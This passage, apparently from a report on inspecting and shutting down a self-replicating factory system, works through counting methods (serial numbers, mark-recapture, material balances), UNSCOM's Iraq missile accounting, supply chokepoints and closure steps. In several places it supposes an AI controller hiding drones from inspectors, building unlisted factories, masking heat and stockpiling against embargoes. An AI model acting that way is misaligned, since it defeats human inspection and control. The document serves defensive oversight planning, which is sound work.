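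Tanks were harder to count because their chassis numbers had gaps. The Germans never put two models in the same block of 100 numbers, so when they changed the design they left the rest of a block unused. Among the Mark II tanks in the analysts' sample, 42 per cent had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10 per cent in the last. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how much of each block the Germans had filled.

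| Product and period | Serial-number estimate | Other Allied intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 900,000–1,200,000 | 186,100 (average for 1943) |
| Trucks, whole of 1942 | 97,300 | about 200,000 | 79,827 |

The analysts estimated from serial numbers that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942, and German records show 342. Allied agencies had believed that Germany was making about 18,000 tanks that year, or 1,500 a month. The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39 per cent too high, but the agencies' figure was about eight times the actual number.

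Numbers on production equipment gave the most useful result for finding factories. German tyre makers numbered their moulds from 1, and each mould left its number on the tyres it made. Analysts could therefore estimate how many moulds a company owned, and could work out its capacity from British experience of how many tyres a mould could make. Shortly before D-Day they had only two Panther tanks to examine, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. The older tank's tyres all came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9 and each appeared at least three times, so the plant evidently had nine moulds. The newer tank's tyres came from three makers, and the highest mould number from one of them was 77, which suggested that it had about 80 moulds. From such figures the analysts estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944. The true number was 276. Inspectors could similarly estimate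 how much equipment drone factories have from the marks that moulds, dies or machine tools leave on the drones.

The wartime analysts also made large mistakes. They underestimated the production of assault guns by 71 per cent in 1942 and 62 per cent in 1943, because their collectors had neglected these vehicles and had no examples of many types. They estimated that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, when it probably made no more than 6,000, because they had counted components and a shortage of sheet metal kept the Germans from assembling them all. Their first report on the V-2 rocket gave a minimum of 670 when there were 1,900, because the early test rockets were numbered separately.

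Self-replication can make the estimate too low in two ways. First, each factory may number its products from 1. If ten factories have each made 1,000 drones, the total is 10,000, but a random sample of 50 drones would typically give an estimate of about 1,000. Inspectors would discover the mistake if they found two drones with the same number. Second, output keeps growing before the newest drones reach the place where inspectors capture them. If total output to date doubles every year and the newest drones take six months to get there, the true total is about 41 per cent higher than the estimate. Inspectors must also subtract machines that have worn out or that crews have destroyed, because the estimate includes every machine made.

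### Mark and recapture

A controller could give its machines random serial numbers, or none at all. Inspectors can then make their own marks, as biologists do when they ring birds or tag fish. They catch and mark M machines, release them, and later catch n machines, of which R have marks. If the marked machines have mixed thoroughly with the others, the share of marked machines should be the same in the second catch as in the whole population:

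R/n = M/N, so N = Mn/R

Suppose inspectors mark and release 200 drones and later catch 300, of which 30 have marks. A tenth of the second catch is marked, so the 200 marked drones should be a tenth of the total, or about 2,000 drones. Inspectors who don't want to release dangerous drones can instead "mark" a drone by photographing scratches or recording a radio signal that will identify it again.

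The estimate depends heavily on the number of marked drones in the second catch. If there are 2,000 drones, the second catch will usually include between 20 and 40 marked ones, depending on chance, which would give estimates from 3,000 down to 1,500. The inspectors can narrow this range by marking and catching more drones.

Production and losses between the two catches also affect the estimate. If factories make new drones but none are lost, the formula gives the population at the second catch. If a fifth of all the drones also wear out, the estimate is 25 per cent higher than that population. In a fast-growing system the two catches should therefore be close together, though far enough apart for the drones to mix.

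A controller that noticed the marks could distort the count. If it made marked drones half as likely to be caught as unmarked ones by keeping them away from inspectors, the inspectors would estimate about 3,800 drones instead of 2,000. Machines that never leave a factory make the estimate too low because they cannot appear in either catch.

Inspectors can estimate the number of factories by comparing two lists. Suppose that analysts find 40 factories in satellite images and 30 from electricity bills, with 24 on both lists. The images show 24 of the 30 factories on the electricity list, or 80 per cent. If they also show 80 per cent of all factories, the total is 40/0.8, or 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four factories are probably on neither.

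This comparison works only if appearing on one list does not make a factory more likely to appear on the other. Both lists would miss an underground factory with its own power supply, for example. Lists that miss the same factories overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate is too low. A third list based on a different kind of evidence, such as deliveries of parts, would help reveal this problem.

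### Material balance

Counting machines does not show whether someone has taken material to build more elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem, since a few kilograms of plutonium could disappear from a plant that handles tonnes. At regular intervals they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a drone factory starts the year with 2,000 tonnes of metal and receives another 15,000. It ships 14,200 tonnes, including finished drones and scrap, and ends the year with 2,650, so 150 tonnes are unaccounted for.

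That might be theft or only measurement error. If the factory measures its 15,000 tonnes of receipts to within 1 per cent, that measurement alone could be off by 150 tonnes. A 100-tonne lunar seed could therefore leave the site without making the balance look unusual. To detect a 100-tonne loss 19 times out of 20, with a false alarm in only one balance in 20, inspectors would need to reduce the balance's typical error to about 30 tonnes, or 0.2 per cent of the year's receipts.

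More frequent balances would help detect a sudden loss. The factory receives 1,250 tonnes a month, and 1 per cent of that is 12.5 tonnes, so a sudden loss of 100 tonnes would be obvious. Someone who took about eight tonnes a month could still hide the theft within each month's error. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel over twelve months, leaving a typical error of about 43 tonnes in the year's total. But if the factory's scales always read 1 per cent too low, the year's error would again be 150 tonnes.

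Counting items avoids part of this problem. A seed may be a small share of a factory's yearly metal, but it also needs computers, motors and bearings, which inspectors can count exactly. A balance of parts that the system must import is the most useful, because inspectors can check it against suppliers' sales records. A factory that mines its own ore has no such records, so inspectors would have to survey the pit and sample the ore to estimate how much metal went in, and it would be hard to keep the error to 1 per cent.

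### How UN inspectors counted Iraq's missiles

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the factories and major parts. Iraq had to declare what it had, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify the declaration and supervise the destruction. UNSCOM's last full account of this work is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). UNSCOM relied mainly on material balances, comparing the weapons and parts Iraq had imported or made with those used or destroyed.

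Iraq secretly kept two-thirds of its working missiles and concealed its attempts to make more. In March 1992 it admitted that it had held back weapons and said it had destroyed them the previous summer, with no inspectors present. UNSCOM then had to verify the destruction from documents and buried wreckage. It tallied the 819 missiles that Iraq had imported as follows.

| What Iraq said happened to them | Missiles | Evidence |
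|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent evidence for some |
| Used in tests and experiments | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent evidence for some |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent evidence for nearly all |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
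| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 85 | Iraqi documents and excavated wreckage |

UNSCOM could trust the total because the supplier had given it delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors excavated the missiles that Iraq had destroyed on its own and identified engines from 83 of the 85. The commission's members concluded in November 1997 that Iraq had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles. But most of the missiles in the table had been fired years earlier, so this conclusion still depended heavily on Iraqi documents.

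The missiles Iraq had tried to make itself were much harder to count, since no supplier could confirm a total. In 1988 Iraq told its missile factories to plan for 1,000, but it maintained that they had not completed any working missiles by January 1991. UNSCOM therefore tried to count the production equipment and the most important parts.

Much of the equipment came from Project 1728, which Iraq described for years as mainly a way to develop welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. Iraq also claimed that the war had destroyed all the project's machines. UNSCOM found more than a hundred of them and established that the project was for making missile engines. UNSCOM had five of the machines destroyed: two that shaped engine chambers and nozzles, two vacuum furnaces and one for balancing pump parts. It tagged eleven others and banned their use for missiles. It released 98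 general-purpose machines, including 54 for turning and milling, because they had legitimate uses and Iraq could easily find similar ones elsewhere. Anyone taking an inventory of self-replicating production would face the same difficulty, because ordinary workshops would also have many of the machines that could build a factory.

Engine parts were harder to account for. Iraq said it had secretly blown some up and melted others. When inspectors dug at the sites and found too few, Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing parts and melted those too. When the melted metal also fell short, it said it had thrown the rest into rivers. UNSCOM gave up trying to count the parts and compared total weights. Iraq presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than the 77 tonnes it claimed to have melted, but only 24 ingots showed signs of engine parts. Comparing weights also could not distinguish a tonne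 of tools from a tonne of critical components. UNSCOM finally asked outside experts to judge what Iraq had been able to make. They concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could have assembled a limited number of engines but could not have made or assembled the gyroscopes to guide its missiles.

When inspections ended in December 1998, UNSCOM had been unable to verify the destruction of seven missiles made in Iraq, find the remains of about 50 warheads, or confirm what had happened to more than 500 tonnes of propellant. An inspector had also found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the document was right, the balance for chemical weapons had started from the wrong figure, and thousands more bombs might have remained in 1991.

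Governments and analysts filled the gaps with estimates of hidden missiles. A Department of Defense account cites a defector who believed in 1996 that Iraq had kept about 40. It also cites UNSCOM's conclusion that year that inspectors could not locate 80 missiles made in Iraq. UNSCOM's 1999 report lists only seven missing missiles. Its figure of about 80 is for engine chamber and nozzle assemblies, most of which Iraq said had failed inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* cites a British claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had kept up to 20 missiles. Even with a database of about a million entries, staff at UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM, identified about 100 unresolved disarmament issues.

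After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found documents that Iraq had apparently never given to the UN. The documents listed the serial numbers of all 819 imported missiles and accounted for 816. Iraqi officials had tried to explain the other three, but the investigators considered the explanations for two of them incomplete. The investigators also learned that Iraq's declaration to the UN had been unreliable because officials had compiled the account of the secret destruction from interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, without matching serial numbers. For example, an engineer's diary recorded that Iraq had used engine 878426 in a flight test in December 1990. Tests on the engine's wreckage showed that it had never been fired, and the officials concluded that a different engine had flown.

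The list also shows that the serial-number formula would have worked badly here. The 45 missiles delivered in 1974 have numbers from 742504 to 742699, a range of 196, presumably because the Soviet factory also made missiles for other customers. Anyone who treated these numbers as consecutive deliveries would have estimated more than four times as many missiles as were delivered.

Iraq had got rid of the weapons that caused most concern. *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (Arms Control Today, 2004) reports that Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser to the survey group, told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the Gulf War. *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*, also in Arms Control Today, covers the group's last material, which still supported the finding that Iraq had no prohibited weapons, though some weapons-related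 equipment was missing. Secret destruction and poor records therefore seem to explain most of the gaps in UNSCOM's accounts.

An account of old missiles could not show whether Iraq was making new ones. UNMOVIC (2004) reported that Iraq bought missile parts and production equipment from 1999 to 2002 and used some of them for the Al Samoud-2, a missile that inspectors ruled illegal in February 2003. With self-replicating production, inspectors would need to keep checking for new factories while trying to account for the old ones.

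### Signs that a count is wrong

Unexplained purchases led UNSCOM to Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq denied having one, so it had declared no weapons for inspectors to count. UNSCOM found that Iraq had materials and equipment suitable for such a programme and could not show any legitimate use for them. In April 1995 it reported a high risk that Iraq had bought them to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme that July, and in August, after a senior general defected, it admitted to having made the weapons.

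Inspectors would learn most from a self-replicating system's purchases of parts that every factory needs but cannot make. If each factory has one control computer and the system has bought 130, inspectors should be able to find all 130. If they find 100 in listed factories and 10 in storage, the other 20 may be in factories they have missed.

Images from above can reveal activity that contradicts the records. Iraq said it had emptied one hiding place for warheads and destroyed the contents by 17 July 1991. According to *Iraq Missile-Related Issues*, images showed that people were still digging there after 12 August and had removed items. New pits, roads or waste heaps could similarly reveal a factory missing from an inventory.

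Electricity use provides a rough check on the number of factories. Suppose each factory uses 4 gigawatt-hours a year and the controller lists 100 factories, which should together use 400 gigawatt-hours. If the electricity company supplied 460, the extra 60 would be enough to run 15 more factories. The extra use could also come from older motors, more computing or a change in what the factories make, so inspectors would need to measure some known factories before drawing a conclusion. Normal electricity use would not prove that the list is complete, because a hidden factory might have its own solar panels.

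Heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the electricity a factory uses becomes heat, apart from the energy stored in refined metals and other products. A factory that uses 4 gigawatt-hours a year therefore gives off almost half a megawatt on average, wherever its power comes from. Even an underground factory must get rid of that heat, so warm air or water where no factory is listed would be a reason to search. The controller might disguise the heat by building next to a power station or an ordinary factory, so inspectors should compare the heat at such sites with what the known equipment should produce.

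Inspectors should also investigate when two of their own counts disagree. Allied analysts could not reconcile their high estimate of V-1 production with the much lower number of launches, and learned of the sheet-metal shortage only later. They had better evidence about German assault guns, because a separate study of the guns mounted on these vehicles gave the true level of production. Ruggles and Brodie report that the analysts knew this figure conflicted with their lower estimate and doubted the lower one, but never adopted the higher.

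## Find the equipment and supplies that replication cannot do without

If every factory depends on a part none of them can make, or on a machine only one of them has, anyone who withholds that part or removes that machine can stop replication without reaching every site. The evidence comes mainly from engineering studies of lunar factories and from statistics on robot components. The four-machine example and the supply calculations are invented.

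### What a system has to supply for itself

A system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it supplies for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath say a system has matter closure if it can perform every operation on materials that its own construction requires, energy closure if it can generate enough power in a usable form, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside help. Parts closure is a narrower test of whether a factory could have made every one of its own parts.

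A factory can pass that test and still replicate very slowly. If it makes only one electric motor a week and a copy of the factory needs 200, each copy will take almost four years, however fast the rest of the plant works. The NASA team therefore asked whether the factory could make each part, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

The Tukey Ratio is one measure of dependence. It divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate, so a fully closed system scores zero. But mass is a poor guide for someone who wants to stop the system. A 100-tonne factory that imports ten kilograms of chips is 99.99 per cent closed, but it cannot make a working copy without them.

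Instructions are much harder to withhold than parts. The complete description of the lunar factory would have taken about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Once someone has copied it, nobody can count on taking it back. But if people or computers elsewhere direct the factory from hour to hour, an arrangement the NASA team also considered, cutting the link would stop the work.

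### The estimate for the lunar factory

The figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure came from studies of space plants that did not replicate. For its own lunar factory, the NASA team calculated something more limited: whether Moon soil could supply the necessary chemical elements. It used an extraction ratio, R, which is the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

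R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the chemical plant recovers. The team assumed that E was 0.93.

For a machine that is 60 per cent iron and 1 per cent copper, R is about 5 for iron, which makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the team's data, and about 750 for copper, which makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the factory extracts every element from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much soil it must dig, so the copper in this machine's wiring means digging about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The lunar design avoided this problem by using aluminium wire, since aluminium is nearly 7 per cent of the soil.

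The team did not know exactly what the factory would consist of, so it tried three compositions. The last column converts its results to a 100-tonne copy.

| Assumed composition | Elements | Soil per kg of machinery for full closure (kg) | Soil per 100-tonne copy (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
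| US industrial materials, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |

All three reach 90 per cent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Reaching 100 per cent requires digging ten to a thousand times as much. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper.

These results concern elements only. A factory with enough silicon in its soil for a chip still needs the equipment to make one. The team's table lists three tonnes of equipment for electronics, in brackets, but the low estimate for the entire fabrication shop is only 137 kilograms, so it evidently excludes that equipment. Freitas and Zachary, writing about the same design, acknowledged that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

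### Why the last few per cent are hardest

Some parts are hard to make because they need tools as precise as themselves. The balls and tracks of a precision bearing must be round to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. The grinding machine that shapes them also turns on bearings, and poor ones would spoil the new parts. A common workshop rule is that the instrument used to measure a part should be about ten times as accurate as the tolerance it checks, and this instrument also has precise moving parts. A system without good bearings or instruments must get some from outside or start with crude tools and use them to make better ones over many rounds.

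Chips present a different difficulty because the plant that makes them is enormous. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery writes that a modern chip foundry costs around 10 billion dollars and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes and a large stock of chemicals. He considers such a plant totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system. A designer who wants a small seed will therefore import chips, which weigh almost nothing.

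Each machine that a designer adds to fill a gap may also create new ones. Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for when this process ends. Let m be the average number of new parts that the system needs in order to make each part already on its list. If m is less than 1, the full list is longer than the original by a factor of

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

If each part adds an average of m new parts to the list, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 when m is 0.5 and to 10,000 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and the system cannot make all its own parts. Standard parts keep m low because one machine can make the same screw for everything. This calculation assumes that m is constant, but chips and instruments probably raise it just as the list nears completion.

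### How much someone could withhold

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of the mass of each copy of itself. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes of imported parts, so 1,000 copies need 4,000 tonnes that a supplier can withhold. If the number of factories doubles every year, about half of those parts are needed in the last year.

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) addresses the same problem for people trying to build a lunar industry. Making nearly everything the industry needs is far easier than making all of it, but an industry that stops there needs more and more imports as it grows. The paper concludes that within a few decades even the tiny computer chips would cost too much to launch.

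A system could prepare for an embargo by stockpiling. If it has F factories and each copy needs v tonnes of imports, it can double n times with a stock of

vF(2ⁿ − 1)

tonnes. The table applies this to 100 factories with a one-year doubling time.

| Years of growth after imports stop | Stock needed at 96% closure (tonnes) | Stock needed at 99.9% closure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 30 |
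| 5 | 12,400 | 310 |
| 10 | 409,200 | 10,230 |

Exponential growth uses up a stockpile quickly because each year takes more parts than all the previous years combined. But a system close to full closure could hide several years' supply in one warehouse. Inspectors need to know how many imported parts are in storage before they can predict when an embargo will stop replication.

An embargo can help even if it leaks. If smugglers still deliver 40 tonnes a year to the 96 per cent closed system, it can build only ten new factories a year, however many it already has, so growth stops being exponential. In the earlier example, crews who could dismantle 100 factories a year could never catch up with a system that had reached 200. With the leaking embargo and no stockpile, they would finish in about 2.2 years. A stockpile of 400 tonnes would allow another 100 factories and extend the campaign to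 about 3.3 years. The crews would also have to take away the imported parts, since each dismantled factory could otherwise supply 4 tonnes of them for a new one.

A system may become independent before anyone imposes an embargo. Metzger and colleagues describe a lunar industry that develops in generations, starting from as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment. The first generation imports complete machines, and the second imports boxes of electronics. The third builds its own circuit boards but still imports the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and the fifth makes its own chips. In their model, the industry becomes self-sufficient in about 20 years. The model assumes that a couple of decades of progress will let robots build lithography machines as easily as people do, which is the most doubtful assumption in the plan. If they are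 right, an embargo would have to begin before the fifth generation to have any effect.

### Map what depends on what

Withholding parts has no effect on a system that has reached full closure, so crews must find equipment inside it that the rest of the system cannot replace. Bradley's *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (1980) offers a way to begin. Bradley had visited a machinery company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, whose workshops could make and repair most of their own tools, and he asked what it would take for such a place to copy itself. His test was to list the parts of every machine and check whether the workshop could make each one.

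The main machines are a lathe, which makes round parts and screw threads, a jig borer, which drills accurately placed holes, and a milling machine, which cuts flat surfaces and grooves. Bradley thought a single universal machine might do all three jobs. His list of things that would still come from outside includes power, motors or drive belts, abrasives, heating for hardening tools, and steel rods and plates. The mobile robots that were to replace the workers would also need computer chips and large memories.

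Under the NASA team's procedure, designers would check whether the factory can assemble its machines, then whether it can produce the subassemblies, parts and materials for them, and the minerals those materials come from. They would also check transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and energy, and add any missing machines. Crews can use the same list to find machines whose removal would leave the factory without one of these capabilities.

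The next example has four classes of equipment. In it, raw materials, energy and instructions are always available, and chips come only from the chip line.

| Equipment | What the system needs to make another |
|---|---|
| Machine tool | Machine tool, robot arm, furnace, chips |
| Robot arm | Machine tool, robot arm, furnace, chips |
| Furnace | Machine tool, robot arm |
| Chip line | Machine tool, robot arm, furnace, chips |

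This table contains several production loops. Machine tools cut the parts for new machine tools. Machine tools and robot arms make each other. The chip line makes chips for the machine tools, which make the parts for the next chip line. If crews remove every example of one class in a loop, the remaining classes may be unable to restart it.

We can test a removal by starting with the classes that survive it, adding everything they can make, and repeating with the larger set until nothing new appears. If all four classes are back, the survivors were a seed. The table gives the results under three conditions.

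| Crews remove every | No stored chips | Enough stored chips | Stored chips and workers who can assemble by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool | Stays stopped | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |
| Robot arm | Stays stopped | Stays stopped | Recovers |
| Furnace | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Chip line | Stays stopped | Recovers | Recovers |

Without stored chips, the smallest seed is a machine tool, a robot arm and a chip line, which together can build the furnace. With stored chips, the seed doesn't need the chip line. If there are also workers to assemble parts by hand, a single machine tool is enough. It makes the parts for a furnace, the workers assemble them, and the two machines and the stored chips then provide the rest. The workers could be people or humanoid robots that the factories made as products.

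*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) gives a general method for finding seeds. It maps every possible collection of machines as a point, with an arrow from each collection to any other that it can make. A collection is a seed if some path of arrows leads from it to the complete set. Four classes of machine give 16 collections, of which two are seeds in the first condition above, four in the second and eight in the third. Twenty classes give more than a million collections, so a real map would need a computer and some simplification.

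Gitik wanted the cheapest seed to send into space, whereas crews must remove at least one member of every possible seed so that none remains. If the system also had a metal printer that could make the same parts as a machine tool, removing all the machine tools would no longer work, because the printer, a robot arm and the chip line would form another seed. Removing all the robot arms would still stop both seeds from replicating, provided nobody can assemble by hand.

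A map of the machines' present methods can also miss cruder ones. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, sophisticated equipment from Earth first builds a more primitive second generation, at roughly the level of the 1700s, and the industry then becomes more advanced again. A system that lost its precision machinery might recover in the same way. The map should therefore include old methods that the controller knows but does not use, with an estimate of how long each would take.

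Crews can often choose which core equipment to remove, and should prefer a type that is scarce and slow to rebuild. Ordinary metalworking machines are a poor choice because they are common and quick to replace. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, calculates that a 25-tonne machine for making steel pipe produces its own mass in pipe every two days. He estimates that a full chain of machines takes 12 to 20 days to turn metal into their own mass of finished parts. If crews miss one such chain, it could replace the others within months. Workshops elsewhere also have similar machines, which is why inspectors in Iraq released 98 of them.

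A chip line is a better target. Metzger and colleagues expect that a lunar industry would put its lithography machines in a single laboratory and ship chips to every other site, because sharing one large plant is more efficient than copying it. Crews would then have only one building to find, unless the system had built a second chip line as a reserve.

### Choose between cutting supplies, cutting power and removing equipment

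The three measures differ most in how quickly they act and in what would restore production.

| Measure | When it takes effect | What delays it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold imported parts | When stocks run out | Stockpiles, smuggling, parts from old machines | Local production or a design without the part |
| Cut energy | At once for plants without backup | Batteries, fuel and on-site generators | The system's own power supply |
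| Remove core equipment | When the last example of the class is gone | Stores of finished parts, equipment under construction | A hidden seed, replacements from outside, cruder methods |

Cutting power stops both replication and the making of product machines, since the same plants do both. However, it leaves all the equipment in place, so production can resume when the power returns. A factory with its own power supply may not stop. Suppose a factory uses 4 gigawatt-hours a year and has solar panels that produce 175 watts per square metre in full sun, the figure Shubov gives for a commercial panel. If the panels average a fifth of that over the year, the factory needs about 13,000 square metres of panels, or nearly two football pitches. It would also need storage to work at night. An array of that size is easy to see from above, and crews could disconnect it.

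Energy can also depend on imported parts. Shubov doubts that a lunar base could make solar cells, because they require semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Withholding cells would leave existing panels running but would limit the power for new factories. The system could use heat engines instead. Shubov would import turbines from Earth but considers Stirling engines, which use a sealed gas and pistons, much simpler to make. In the designs he cites, a one-megawatt turbine has a mass of 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt and a Stirling engine 18 to 30, although he notes that much lighter Stirling engines are possible. Switching would probably slow the system's growth, because each new factory would need a heavier power plant.

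Ellery takes redesign much further by leaving out modern chips. His proposed lunar system would use simple analogue circuits and vacuum tubes, which controlled electronic equipment before transistors. It would print a small electronic neural network for each task instead of using a general-purpose computer. His group built a circuit with two artificial neurons that steered a desktop robot around obstacles.

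The demonstration is a long way from a factory. When Ellery wrote, his group had not yet printed such circuits. It had printed the steel layers of a motor core, but the struts connecting them would waste energy as stray currents. His design would also replace one critical item with another, the motor, which he treats as the key to the whole system because a lathe, a drill, a pump and a digging robot all need motors. The system would still need some deliveries from Earth, including salt, which he deliberately keeps as an import as a means of control.

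Chips would be harder to leave out of a system controlled by a modern AI. The system might run its lathes with vacuum tubes, but the AI could not run on them at any useful speed. The AI could continue on the computers it already has, however, so an embargo on chips would limit the system's growth long before it shut the AI down.

Factories can also get parts by dismantling product machines. The earlier example had 100 factories and about 83,800 drones. If 400 drones contain enough processors and motors for one factory, the drones could equip about 210 more factories, or over a year and a half of growth. Gitik's method allows for this by counting a dismantled machine as a resource. An embargo may therefore fail unless crews also keep the factories from getting their drones back.

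The measures work best together. Cutting power can hold production down for days or weeks while crews remove the core equipment, and an embargo can stop the owners from buying replacements. The embargo should start first if the system has little in stock. But if announcing it would lead the owners to stockpile supplies or hide equipment, surprise may matter more than the extra weeks of shortage. The next section examines the Allied bombing of German ball-bearing plants, which planners hoped would cause a similar shortage.

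### Where robot production is vulnerable today

The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of reducers, the gearboxes between motors and joints that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year that are precise enough for robots. They estimate that each humanoid needs six, so production can't exceed 500,000 humanoids a year. A second type, cycloidal reducers, gives the same ceiling, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. That ceiling is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. It assumes that robot makers get the world's entire supply, so the real ceiling is lower.

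Denain and Rivière expect the ceiling to rise because reducer makers can expand fairly easily. Reducers need accuracy in micrometres, rather than the nanometres chips need, and can be made without clean rooms. On existing plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A sudden jump in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million. More dexterous hands would lower these numbers of humanoids. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other humanoid makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

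Scarce parts are useful for control only if someone can keep them from the buyer. The Liuzhou plant is designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. At six planetary reducers each, it would need 60,000, or 2 per cent of world output. If an embargo blocked nine-tenths of the world's supply, the rest would still be five times what the plant needs, and it could get enough if it outbid other buyers. An effective embargo would therefore need nearly every maker to cooperate, including the Chinese companies that are expanding fastest. A system with good machine tools might also learn to make its own reducers.

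Bearings are even less promising, since manufacturers make tens of billions a year, far more than robots could use. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, are scarcer. Existing supplies of each would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. All these ceilings apply to robots, which are product machines. They limit the number of factories only as far as new factories need robots to build or run them.

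Advanced chipmaking is far more concentrated. In 2026 three companies, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, make nearly all of the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes most of them. All three rely on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Factories elsewhere, including in China, make somewhat older designs without these machines. Many more plants make the simpler chips that control motors, so the concentration matters mainly for processors that train or run large AI models.

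Withholding lithography machines would take effect slowly, because existing chip plants could keep running for years on the machines they have. Withholding finished processors would take effect sooner but be harder to enforce, because they are so small. If each Liuzhou robot needed one 50-gram processor, a full year's supply would weigh half a tonne and fit in a van.

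## Close the production lines and remove the equipment

Cutting off supplies slows a self-replicating system, but crews still have to close the running factories. Nobody has closed a self-replicating factory. The nearest evidence comes from the wartime bombing of German industry, the inspected destruction of chemical weapons plants, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian drone factories. The calculations below use the invented system from earlier: 100 factories whose number doubles every year, each making 1,000 drones a year.

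### The order of work

Crews should first stop all shipments of production equipment. A machine tool or robot arm that leaves before its factory closes can help start another factory elsewhere, and each later step gives the owners more warning to move equipment. The freeze should also cover building sites, because a half-finished factory may need only a few more deliveries to be completed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, includes a version of this rule. Its members must follow a set procedure to close the plants where they made chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the treaty's inspectors, describes the procedure in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. To close a plant, a member must block the roads, railways and other routes that heavy transport would use, except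 for agreed work. It must also list the production equipment it has transferred or received since 1946, including who the other party was, the date and what became of the equipment. Similar records for a self-replicating system could lead crews to factories missing from their inventory.

The next step is to stop the factories from building new factories, even if the product lines have to run a little longer. In a plant like von Tiesenhausen's, where parts for new factories go to a separate store, crews could begin by locking that store. Suppose that in the first month crews can stop only one kind of work across all 100 factories. If they stop replication, the factories make about 8,300 more drones that month. If they stop drone production instead, the factories build about six more factories. If nobody found those six, they would make 8,300 drones within about a year, and their number would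 keep doubling. Crews who were certain of finding every new factory could reasonably stop drone production first, especially if the drones were killing people.

Once production has stopped, crews should copy the factory's records and empty its furnaces, since metal that sets inside a furnace can ruin it. They should then disconnect the power cables. An order to stop sent through the controller can be reversed by another order, but somebody has to go to a disconnected cable to reconnect it. Owners of chemical weapons plants must disconnect the control equipment and utilities, and fit blind flanges (solid plates bolted across pipes) so that nobody can add or remove chemicals.

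Cutting power to a whole region is a cruder alternative, and it also affects homes and hospitals. The Allies never made the German power system a main target in the Second World War, partly because they believed that the Germans could switch power from one area to another. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German records and questioned German officials, concluded in its *Summary Report* (1945) that this belief was wrong. It calculated that destroying 95 power stations would have removed more than half of Germany's generating capacity. Nobody tested this estimate, but the Germans feared that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the power stations were.

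Crews should then secure the spare parts and the tooling, meaning the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape or hold a particular part. A factory that still has its tooling can return to work soon after its machines are repaired. In a self-replicating system, a large store of spares could also equip a new factory. The chemical weapons rules require the declared inventory to include spare parts for specialised equipment. They also let owners make routine safety repairs while a plant awaits destruction, but do not let them replace any process equipment.

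### Disable, dismantle or destroy

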